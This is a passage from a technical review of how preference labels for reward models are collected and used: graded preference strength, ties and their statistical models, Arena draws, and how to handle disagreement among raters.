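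The 87% figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward from the plain model by 7.6 would produce the same fall without correcting any of its 433 mistakes. Under the plain loss, rewards can keep growing for as long as the model fits its training pairs. With learned thresholds, the penalty on the thresholds also restrains the rewards, as the paper's training curves show, so the errors should be smaller too.

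A fairer measure would divide the average error by the typical reward difference on correctly ranked pairs. If those differences averaged 15 for the plain model and 2 for the threshold model, the errors would be about a quarter of the typical difference in both cases. The paper doesn't report this ratio.

The scale still has meaning, however, because under the Bradley–Terry model a difference of 3.83 corresponds to 98% confidence. The plain model was therefore badly overconfident when it was wrong. A developer could correct much of that by rescaling its rewards on held-out pairs, and some reinforcement learning methods already divide rewards by their spread. The fall in the number of errors is the more useful result, because rescaling can't produce it. But it comes from one run of each model, and 282 errors in 2,985 test pairs implies an accuracy of 91%, well above the 84.3 in the table.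 RewardBench averages over categories of unequal size, which may explain some of that gap.

### Predicting the exact label

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how often the threshold model predicts the rater's exact label. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on that dataset's validation pairs, the model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level 85% of the time. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on 448 pairs from that dataset, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

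About 22% of HelpSteer2's merged labels are 0, and another 33% are −1 or +1. Always guessing 0 would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The threshold model does better than that, so it has learned something about strength, but it is exactly right only about eight percentage points more often.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether thresholds must be learned together with the rewards. They trained models with the rival losses, froze them, and fitted thresholds afterwards. The frozen models predicted the exact label 11–16% of the time and came within one level 37–49% of the time. This is worse than always guessing 0, which also casts doubt on the comparison.

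This is probably because the researchers fitted the thresholds on the training pairs. A model that has memorised those pairs scores the two outputs in each much further apart than it does for new pairs, so the thresholds are in the wrong places for new pairs. With the margin loss, for example, exact accuracy was 29% on the training pairs and 16% on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have been a better test and might have closed much of the gap.

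### Corrupted labels

Moving every HelpSteer2 label by one level barely changed the RewardBench score. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds, but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so there was no consistent bias for the thresholds to correct.

The corruption never reversed a preference. For example, it changed a "slightly better" to either a 0 or a "better". The researchers also replaced labels with random ones, which often did reverse the preference. The average RewardBench score fell from 84.3 to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 75.7 with half, and to 53.2, close to guessing, with all of them.

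So ranking accuracy depended heavily on the direction of the labels and very little on their exact strength. This is some evidence that a finer scale wouldn't help much, at least on benchmarks that only check which response gets the higher reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because errors that are as likely to raise a label's strength as to lower it leave the average strength of similar pairs roughly unchanged, and the model could still have learned from that average.

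The results give another indication of how much scores vary by chance. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 72.6 after the researchers moved three quarters of the labels and 88.1 after they moved all of them, and the extra corruption surely didn't improve its reasoning.

### Ratings against graded comparisons

HelpSteer2 allows a more direct test of whether strength helps, because Wang and colleagues trained models on the same comparisons with and without it. They could also compare both with the five-point ratings that the same raters had given to single responses. Their reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those Afsharrad and colleagues used:

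| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with plain loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Using preference strength raised the score by 1.2 points with the scaled loss but didn't raise it with the margin loss. Both losses used the same labels, so a developer who had tried only the margin loss would have concluded that strength didn't help. With about 3,000 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so the gain from the scaled loss is plausible but not certain.

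A model trained only on ratings did as well as the best model trained only on comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the raters recorded. Combining the two formats raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that they capture different information. This fits their finding that raters often preferred one of two responses they had scored equally.

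The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained chatbots directly on the comparisons with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly three points. On AlpacaEval they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. These differences are too small to show that using preference strength helped. But DPO also did much worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, so it may have been a poor way to use the labels.

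### Changing the menu itself

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closer to testing the scale. They had 1,095 people rate AI responses for toxicity and other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then collapsed the toxicity ratings into three-level and two-level versions, and used each of the three versions to train seven language models with DPO. Training on the five-point version reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the two-level version.

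Some of this gain may have come from having more data, because the two-level version left out every neutral rating and its models were trained on fewer examples. None of the models were reward models. Most importantly, every participant used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the ratings afterwards. This tests what a developer loses by discarding detail, but people who see only two options may think about a response differently.

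Some argue for shorter menus because raters find them easier to use consistently. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, warns that scales with several levels produce noisy labels for borderline cases, and cites agreement of about 89% on yes-or-no checklists. But shorter menus raise agreement even when raters' judgements stay the same. In the five-label example from the threshold view, two raters comparing responses 1.0 apart choose different labels 74% of the time. Given a forced choice, they would disagree only 39% of the time, because a forced choice records less detail.

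Shorter scales may also help later in training, when the AI system is trained on the rewards. *CoRPO* (2025) compares rewards of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with rewards from 0 to 10. On familiar tasks, the average score over 16 attempts was 0.56 with the shorter scale and 0.37 with the longer one, although the chance that at least one attempt succeeded was slightly lower with the shorter scale (0.83 versus 0.85). Only the shorter scale includes negative values, so the number of levels may not fully explain these differences. A developer could still collect fine labels from raters and round the rewards afterwards.

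No published trial seems to have randomly assigned raters different menus for the same pairs and compared the resulting reward models. The evidence for longer menus therefore comes from Liu and colleagues' simulated raters, while the experiments with human labels mainly show that the choice of loss determines whether recorded preference strength is useful. Such a trial should also hold cost constant. Kaufmann and colleagues got their 3.0-point gain on real data from agreement among four raters, so a developer might learn more about preference strength by paying for another forced choice than by adding another label to the menu.

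## What a tie means and how to use it

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, most of the gain from offering raters more labels came from adding a third one, the tie. The simulated raters called a tie only when the population was closely divided. But real raters can choose "tie" for several reasons, and a reward model shouldn't treat all ties alike.

### What the rater may be reporting

Suppose a rater reads two thank-you notes and clicks "tie". If the notes are equally good, the right reward difference is 0. But one may be better by less than Luce's just noticeable difference, and then the right difference is small but not 0.

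A tie may also mean that the rater sees large differences she can't weigh against each other, because one note is much warmer and the other follows the instructions much more closely. A developer can test for this by correcting an obvious spelling mistake in note A and asking again, then repeating the test with only note B corrected. If the notes were equal, the corrected one should win each time. If the rater still calls a tie both times, her answers don't fit any model that gives each note a reward and predicts a tie when the rewards differ by less than a fixed threshold. Each correction is large enough for her to notice, so the two together are worth more than twice the threshold, and at least one of them should have produced a winner.

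She may also think that both notes are bad. A reward difference of 0 is right here too, but the label doesn't record that neither note is usable. Or she may not have read closely, in which case her tie contains no information about the notes, and training on it pushes two rewards closer together when they may belong far apart.

A single "tie" button combines all five cases, but some menus have separate options for some of them. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that they couldn't compare two clips, and the HelpSteer datasets have an option for marking both responses as invalid.

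### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians have two standard ways to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace them to different starting points. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that a judge's perception isn't sharp enough to detect small differences. Their judge calls a tie whenever her impression of the difference is within $\ln\lambda$ of zero. With $d = r_A - r_B$, this gives

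$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\lambda^2-1}{(1+\lambda e^{-d})(1+\lambda e^{d})}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, the threshold is 0.41. Two responses with equal rewards tie with probability $(\lambda-1)/(\lambda+1)$, which is 20% when $\lambda$ is 1.5.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. He required the odds of A beating B to stay at $e^d$ whether or not ties are possible, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

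$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(A \succ B)$$

Equal responses tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$, so a $\nu$ of 0.25 also gives 20%. This table shows, in per cent, how ties become rarer as the reward difference grows:

| Reward difference | A wins (Rao–Kupper) | Tie (Rao–Kupper) | B wins (Rao–Kupper) | Tie (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
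| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 64 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| 2.0 | 83 | 9 | 8 | 14 |
| 3.0 | 93 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5.0 | 99 | under 1 | under 1 | 4 |

The models also give different win ratios for pairs that don't tie. At a difference of 1.0, A wins 2.7 times as often as B in Davidson's model and 3.3 times as often in Rao and Kupper's. The ratio is higher in Rao and Kupper's model because a rater who mistakenly leans towards B usually leans only slightly, so she is more likely to call a tie than when she correctly leans towards A.

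### How each treatment changes the rewards

A developer who doesn't want to model ties can drop the tied pairs, withhold the tie option so that raters must choose, or give each tie a label of one half, as Christiano and colleagues did. The next table shows the reward difference that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from unlimited data if the true difference were 1.0. Forced choices made by coin toss share a column with labels of one half because both have the same effect on average, although coin tosses add noise.

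| Model of the rater | Ties between equal responses | Drop the ties | Label them one half, or have raters toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 20% | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Rao–Kupper | 50% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Davidson | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties loses data but doesn't distort the rewards. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties exaggerates the differences between rewards, and labelling each tie as one half causes a smaller error.

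Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the error for a Rao–Kupper rater who has no tie option and chooses at random whenever she would have called a tie:

$$\text{learned difference} = d + \ln\frac{2\lambda + (1+\lambda^2)e^{-d}}{1+\lambda^2+2\lambda e^{-d}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the reward model underestimates the difference. The error can't exceed $\ln\big((1+\lambda^2)/2\lambda\big)$, which is 0.08 for a $\lambda$ of 1.5 and 0.51 for a $\lambda$ of 3. Proportionally, the error is largest for small differences. Near zero, it approaches a fraction of the difference equal to the square of the chance that equal responses tie, which is 4% if they tie 20% of the time and 25% if they tie half the time. A developer whose raters seldom report ties can therefore ignore the problem.

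Liu, Ge and Zhu propose subtracting this error inside the loss, which works like a margin that changes with the reward difference. They also trained on preference data in which language models had marked the ties, and found that the Rao–Kupper model consistently did better than the Bradley–Terry model. They say the main limitation of their work is the lack of ties marked by human raters.

The derivation depends on raters choosing at random when they have no tie option. If a rater instead follows even a faint impression, as Thurstone assumed, she picks A with probability $\sigma(d)$ and there is no error to correct. HelpSteer2's raters showed preferences between equally scored responses, which gives Thurstone's assumption some support. Real raters probably choose at random in some cases and follow a faint impression in others.

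Whether this is an error depends on what the reward should measure. If labels should average to the share of people who prefer A, as Liu and colleagues (a different team) require, one half is the correct value for a tie.

### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues put the two formulas into DPO and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. DPO bases a response's reward on how much more likely training has made it, so the difference between two rewards measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. They set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\nu$ to 1, which makes responses with equal rewards tie half the time.

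All the ties in these experiments were simulated. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions became a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores became a tied pair. For summarisation, the researchers used DPO to train a model on all of an existing dataset of compared summaries, then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt as tied. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

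Ordinary DPO did worse at nearly every distance from the starting model when its training data also included tied pairs with one response marked as the winner, much as in a forced choice. DPO-RK and DPO-D used the same tied pairs but performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the starting model.

The theory of DPO suggests why. As in the example of the strained raters, ideal training multiplies the odds of the preferred response by an amount that depends on the strength of the preference and on $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a tie the multiplier is 1, so training should leave the odds between the two responses unchanged.

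The researchers then tested whether the translation models could tell new clear pairs from new tied pairs, using 3,980 of each. These are the results with $\beta$ at 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Average reward difference, clear pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added with a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
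| DPO-RK | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DPO-D | 79.6% | 67.9% | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The first three rows use the Rao–Kupper formula to decide whether a pair is tied, and the last row uses Davidson's.

Ordinary DPO often produced a larger reward difference between two translations of nearly equal quality than its average difference for clear pairs. Adding ties with a forced winner made all the differences smaller, but the spread on tied pairs was still twice the average difference on clear pairs. With DPO-RK and DPO-D, the spread on tied pairs was less than half the average on clear pairs. Rescaling the rewards can't explain this, because it would change the spread and the average by the same factor. However, BLEURT defined the ties in both training and testing, and each model was trained with only one random seed.

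TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization) is a further variant of DPO that makes a tie a third possible outcome.

Liu and colleagues tested the simpler treatment, in which a tie gets the label one half. They trained reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which they simulated from the scores of a larger reward model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

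| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, every mixture did better than training without ties, by between 0.4 and 1.7 points, though several of these gains are within the variation between runs. There was no clear pattern on RewardBench, where Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

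Ties had a much larger effect on confidence. Liu and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss against the larger model's estimate of the share of people who would prefer each response. For Gemma, the loss was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties, while predicting 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69. The model trained without ties ranked most pairs correctly but was far too confident. In this simulation, an untied label always goes to the response that the larger model prefers, so without ties little kept the reward differences from growing.

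The total number of pairs was fixed, so each tie replaced a pair with a winner. At 75% ties, the reward models had only 8,192 pairs with a winner and were still about as accurate. But a developer usually has both kinds of pair already and must decide whether to keep the ties. That decision calls for a comparison Liu and colleagues don't report, between training on the 8,192 pairs with a winner alone and training on them together with the ties. They expect worse results without the ties.

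They also argue against using the Rao–Kupper model for reward models because it adds a parameter to tune, needs more parameters when raters have more labels to choose from, and predicts the chance of a tie, which RLHF doesn't need. The first two points are weaker now that Afsharrad and colleagues have trained the thresholds together with the rewards. On the third, they overlook that a reward model trained to predict ties can also learn from them how close two rewards should be.

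### Draws between chatbots

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three datasets of public chatbot comparisons from Arena. In each comparison, called a "battle", a visitor types a query, reads two anonymous answers and picks a winner or declares a draw. The largest dataset has 106,000 battles among 55 language models. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each dataset were draws.

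Arena-style ratings score a battle between two models like a game of chess. A win moves points from the loser to the winner, and a draw moves their ratings closer together. This makes sense if a draw is evidence that the models are equally good.

To test that, Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, though they still predicted the draws. For Elo, the rating system from chess, accuracy on one dataset rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Across the datasets, the average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for three other systems. Leaving out the same number of battles at random had almost no effect, so using less data doesn't alone explain the gain. The gains are small, but it is surprising that discarding a third of the results helped at all.

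The gap between two models' ratings hardly predicted draws. The researchers grouped all 106,000 battles by the size of this gap and calculated a risk ratio for each group, where 1 means that draws were as common as usual. The ratio stayed close to 1 except in the 10% of battles with the largest gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96.

The Rao–Kupper model partly predicts a weak relationship between rating gap and draw rate. If equal models draw 35% of the time, models 100 Elo points apart should still draw 33% of the time, a ratio of 0.93 to the rate for equal models. At 200 points, they should draw 26% of the time, a ratio of 0.76. Tang and colleagues group the gaps by percentile rather than by points, so their result conflicts with the Rao–Kupper model only if the largest gaps were well over 100 points.

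Whether a battle ended in a draw depended more on the query. GPT-4.1 rated each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5 for 3,000 of the battles. Compared with other battles, draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of other battles were draws, about 48% of battles with the easiest queries would be. The most subjective queries had fewer draws, while most other ratings made no significant difference.

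These results fit the simplest meaning of a tie, that the two answers are equally good. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both say Paris. The draw is good evidence about the answers but poor evidence about which model is better. Ignoring draws may therefore be right for the Arena leaderboard, which rates models, but not for training a reward model, which scores a response to a particular prompt.

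The results are also weak evidence against the idea that draws often mean both answers were bad. If they did, draws should be more common for the hardest queries, and Tang and colleagues found no significant increase there. However, the sample may have contained too few hard queries to reveal one. The study also doesn't show how many draws came from visitors who didn't read closely.

The largest dataset alone contains well over 30,000 human ties, which would be enough to repeat the training experiments without simulated ones.

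### Equally correct answers

A reward model may also score one answer well above another when no preference is justified. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, and the incorrect answer "brown" 0.5. The correct answers differ by at most 0.4 and the lowest is 2.1 above "brown", so the model passes both parts. A model that gives the same answers 5.0, 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 passes only the first. Training on its rewards would favor "red" over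 "violet" much more strongly than "violet" over "brown".

These are some of the scores on the ties test from the 2025 paper, alongside each model's average over all six parts of the benchmark:

| Model | Ties | Average of all parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
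| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

With 102 prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly four points, so the differences among the middle three mean little. The range from 67 to 91 is too wide to be due to chance. The model with the best average scored well below the leader on ties, so choosing correct answers and treating them equally are partly separate skills.

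Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. The one based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3. One based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 when trained on one dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. A reward model can therefore learn to treat equally good answers alike without tie labels, perhaps because forced choices between such answers go both ways and cancel out. No one has tested whether human tie labels would achieve the same result with less data.

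Scores on the ties test predicted later performance less well than scores on most other parts of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues measured that performance by letting each reward model pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They point out that none of those tasks directly requires the skill the ties test measures. If several of the 16 answers are correct, picking any of them earns full marks, even if the reward model prefers it for an arbitrary reason. Arbitrary preferences should matter more in reinforcement learning, where a system that gets a higher reward for "red" may stop giving the other six answers.

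## Whether disagreement near a boundary is noise or information

When two raters pick opposite winners, their labels move the two outputs' rewards closer together, as a tie would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such disagreement is the only evidence in forced-choice labels about the size of a reward difference, but developers often treat it as noise and take a vote to remove it.

### How disagreement reveals size

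Raters who never erred would say "A is better" every time, whether the reward difference was 0.2 or 2.0. Raters who err as the Bradley–Terry model predicts choose A 55% of the time at 0.2 and 88% of the time at 2.0. If $p$ is the share who choose A, solving the formula for the reward difference gives

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Removing the errors would therefore leave only the ranking.

With $n$ labels on a pair, the standard error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The term $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and only 0.0066 for a pair 5.0 apart, so one label on the even pair is as informative about the difference as 38 labels on the lopsided one. Labels near the boundary between "A is better" and "B is better" are therefore the most useful for estimating the size of a difference. Each is still weak evidence, since a hundred labels on a nearly even pair give a standard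 error of 0.2, which is barely enough to distinguish a difference of 0.2 from zero.

### Lapses, single labels and votes

The derivation needs errors to become rarer as the difference grows. Some errors don't. Christiano and colleagues made their 10% allowance for random answers because they expected a rater's chance of a mistake to stay above zero even when one clip was far better. Half of those random answers favour A, so the chance of choosing A becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$:

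| True difference | A chosen, no lapses | A chosen, 10% random answers | Difference learned if the developer ignores lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 8.0 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

Lapses have little effect near the boundary, but they make differences of 5.0 and 8.0 between outputs almost impossible to tell apart. A developer who knows the lapse rate can correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did, but would still need about 12,000 labels on each pair to distinguish a preference rate of 94.4% from one of 95.0% with any confidence.

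When a dataset has one label per pair, what a reward model learns from disagreement depends on how well it pools similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs each compare a slightly warmer thank-you note with a colder one, and 55 labels favour the warmer note. A reward model that uses warmth as a shared feature can learn a reward difference of about 0.2. A model that memorises the individual notes can instead fit all 100 labels by scoring the warmer note much higher in 55 pairs and much lower in the other 45.

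There is some evidence that pooling works when the dataset is large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, with one draw per comparison. The draws reversed 33.6% of the labels, about as many as expected if every pair were 0.7 apart. The results followed the same type of scaling curve as with error-free labels, though a little less tightly, and the researchers suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. However, real errors may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the simulated ones did by construction.

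Majority voting discards information because a 2–1 vote produces the same label as a 3–0 vote. Three raters all agree 26% of the time at a difference of 0.2 and 69% of the time at 2.0, so the split is evidence of the size of the difference. A three-rater majority still preserves some of this information because it is sometimes wrong. It favours A in 57% of pairs at 0.2 and 96% at 2.0, from which a reward model would learn differences of 0.3 and 3.2. Both are too large, but their ratio is about right. With 101 raters, the majority would favour A 84% of the time at 0.2 and practically always at 2.0, so its labels would have much the same problem as those of a rater who never errs.

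### Four reasons for a split

Every split so far has come from perceptual error, such as when a rater overlooks the third line in thank-you note A. Raters can also disagree because they have different thresholds, or different values, as when one cares about warmth and another about the two-line limit. The instructions may also be ambiguous. A guideline to choose "the more helpful note", for example, doesn't specify whether the two-line limit is a strict rule.

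These causes leave different traces:

| Cause of the split | Same rater asked again | Can raters pick opposite winners? | What would reduce the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | Often changes her label | Yes | More care, or averaging |
| Different thresholds | Repeats her label | No | Shared examples of each label |
| Different values | Repeats her label | Yes | Only a decision about whose values to follow |
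| Open instructions | Changes it if she reads them differently | Yes | A more specific guideline |

Real raters combine these causes, and some are inconsistent for reasons particular to them, as the repeated scores in PRISM suggested. The distinction still matters, because the formula derived above converts a share into the size of a difference only when the disagreement comes from perceptual error. If raters split 55–45 over values, the share shows only how many people hold each view, and the 45% who prefer B may prefer it strongly.

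### What divides real raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, using individual labels that the public releases had merged. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. For 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, they inferred each rater's preference from the helpfulness scores that rater gave the two responses. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

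They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten categories. A pair can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
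| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Neither is wrong, and a rater who wants a quick answer will disagree with one who wants to think it through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes.

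The evidence supports this for many pairs, but less firmly than the percentages suggest. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, and they agreed only moderately on the categories (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6). Many pairs differ in length even when every rater agrees, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused the split. Counting the same differences in undisputed pairs would help show whether they are more common in disputed ones.

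More importantly for disagreement near a boundary, the definition excludes pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Disagreements on these pairs, including the split votes behind HelpSteer2's merged scores of 0, are the most likely to come from perceptual error. The study shows that strong disagreement is often more than noise, but the cause of mild disagreement is still unknown.

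Zhang and colleagues also tested what reward models learn from such data. The next table gives the average gap between the rewards of the two responses for a model trained on HelpSteer2's merged scores, and how often a language model acting as a judge declared a winner:

| Pairs | Average reward gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
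| Raters agree on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverge | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters diverge, with significant preferences both ways | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the judge was as decisive as when raters agreed. The reward gap for these pairs was somewhat smaller than the gap for agreed pairs, but much closer to it than to the gap for ties.

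Training on every rater's label, instead of the majority's, should help if the derivation above applies. It made Bradley–Terry reward models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average predicted chance that raters would prefer the winner fell from 79% to 67%. But it didn't help identify contested pairs. When pairs were ranked from smallest to largest reward difference, strongly contested pairs ranked no higher than the rest. A single number per response is poorly suited to finding them, because a pair that everyone calls a tie and a pair that splits raters into two equal camps should both have a reward difference of 0.

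### When one rater could defend two labels

A single rater may also find more than one label reasonable, because the item lacks context or the instructions define a property such as "toxic" incompletely. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases and proposes letting the rater mark every label she could defend, which it calls a response set. On a graded scale, she could report a borderline case directly by ticking both "slightly better" and "better". Under Lipman's theorem she has no reason to choose between the two labels at random, and a response set doesn't require her to choose.

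Forced choices can't replace response sets, which record every answer a rater finds reasonable. If half the raters call a comment toxic, the raters may be firmly divided, or they may all find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the menu has a defined option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must use whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

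Making raters choose one label can reverse a decision when some of them would have accepted both. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic, and the developer removes comments that at least half of raters would accept as toxic. If 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic" would also have ticked "toxic", another 18% of all raters accept the label, which brings the total to 58%. The comment therefore meets the threshold for removal, but the developer would keep it if they relied on the 40% figure.

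To measure the effect, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked the models for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. They had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the human response sets by varying the share of raters who would also have accepted the label they didn't pick. They took the range of that share from the models, which differed widely. On one fluency task, the share ran from 0.1 to 0.53.

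In the toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. Against the simulated response sets, the best judge was Mistral Small, which forced choices had ranked seventh of eight. Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The best forced-choice measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, did nearly as well as response sets until the share reached 0.2 to 0.3. How serious the problem is in practice therefore depends on that share, which the experiment did not measure in people. Measuring it looks practical, since about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to recover most of the benefit in the simulations.

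The experiment is about choosing a judge, not training a reward model. But a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels would learn to settle borderline cases the way the judge does.

### Filtering, smoothing, correcting and weighting

A developer with split labels has several treatments to choose from. Filtering keeps only pairs on which raters agree. Smoothing gives every pair the same soft label, such as 90% for the chosen response. Correction assumes that some known share of labels are the wrong way round and subtracts their effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction used in robust DPO. If $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, and $L_{\text{as labelled}}$ and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ are the ordinary losses for the label and its opposite, then

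$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{as labelled}} - \epsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\epsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. The formula works well for lapses. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the correction recovers a difference of 2.0 from the 84.3% in the table of lapses.

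It goes wrong when the errors depend on the reward difference. The next table shows what a reward model would learn from unlimited data if all the disagreement followed the Bradley–Terry model and there were no lapses:

| Treatment | True difference 0.2 | True difference 2.0 | True difference 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every label | 0.20 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Majority of three | 0.30 | 3.20 | 8.92 |
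| Keep only unanimous groups of three | 0.60 | 6.00 | 15.00 |
| Smooth by 10% | 0.16 | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| Correct for an assumed 10% flip rate | 0.25 | 3.71 | No limit |

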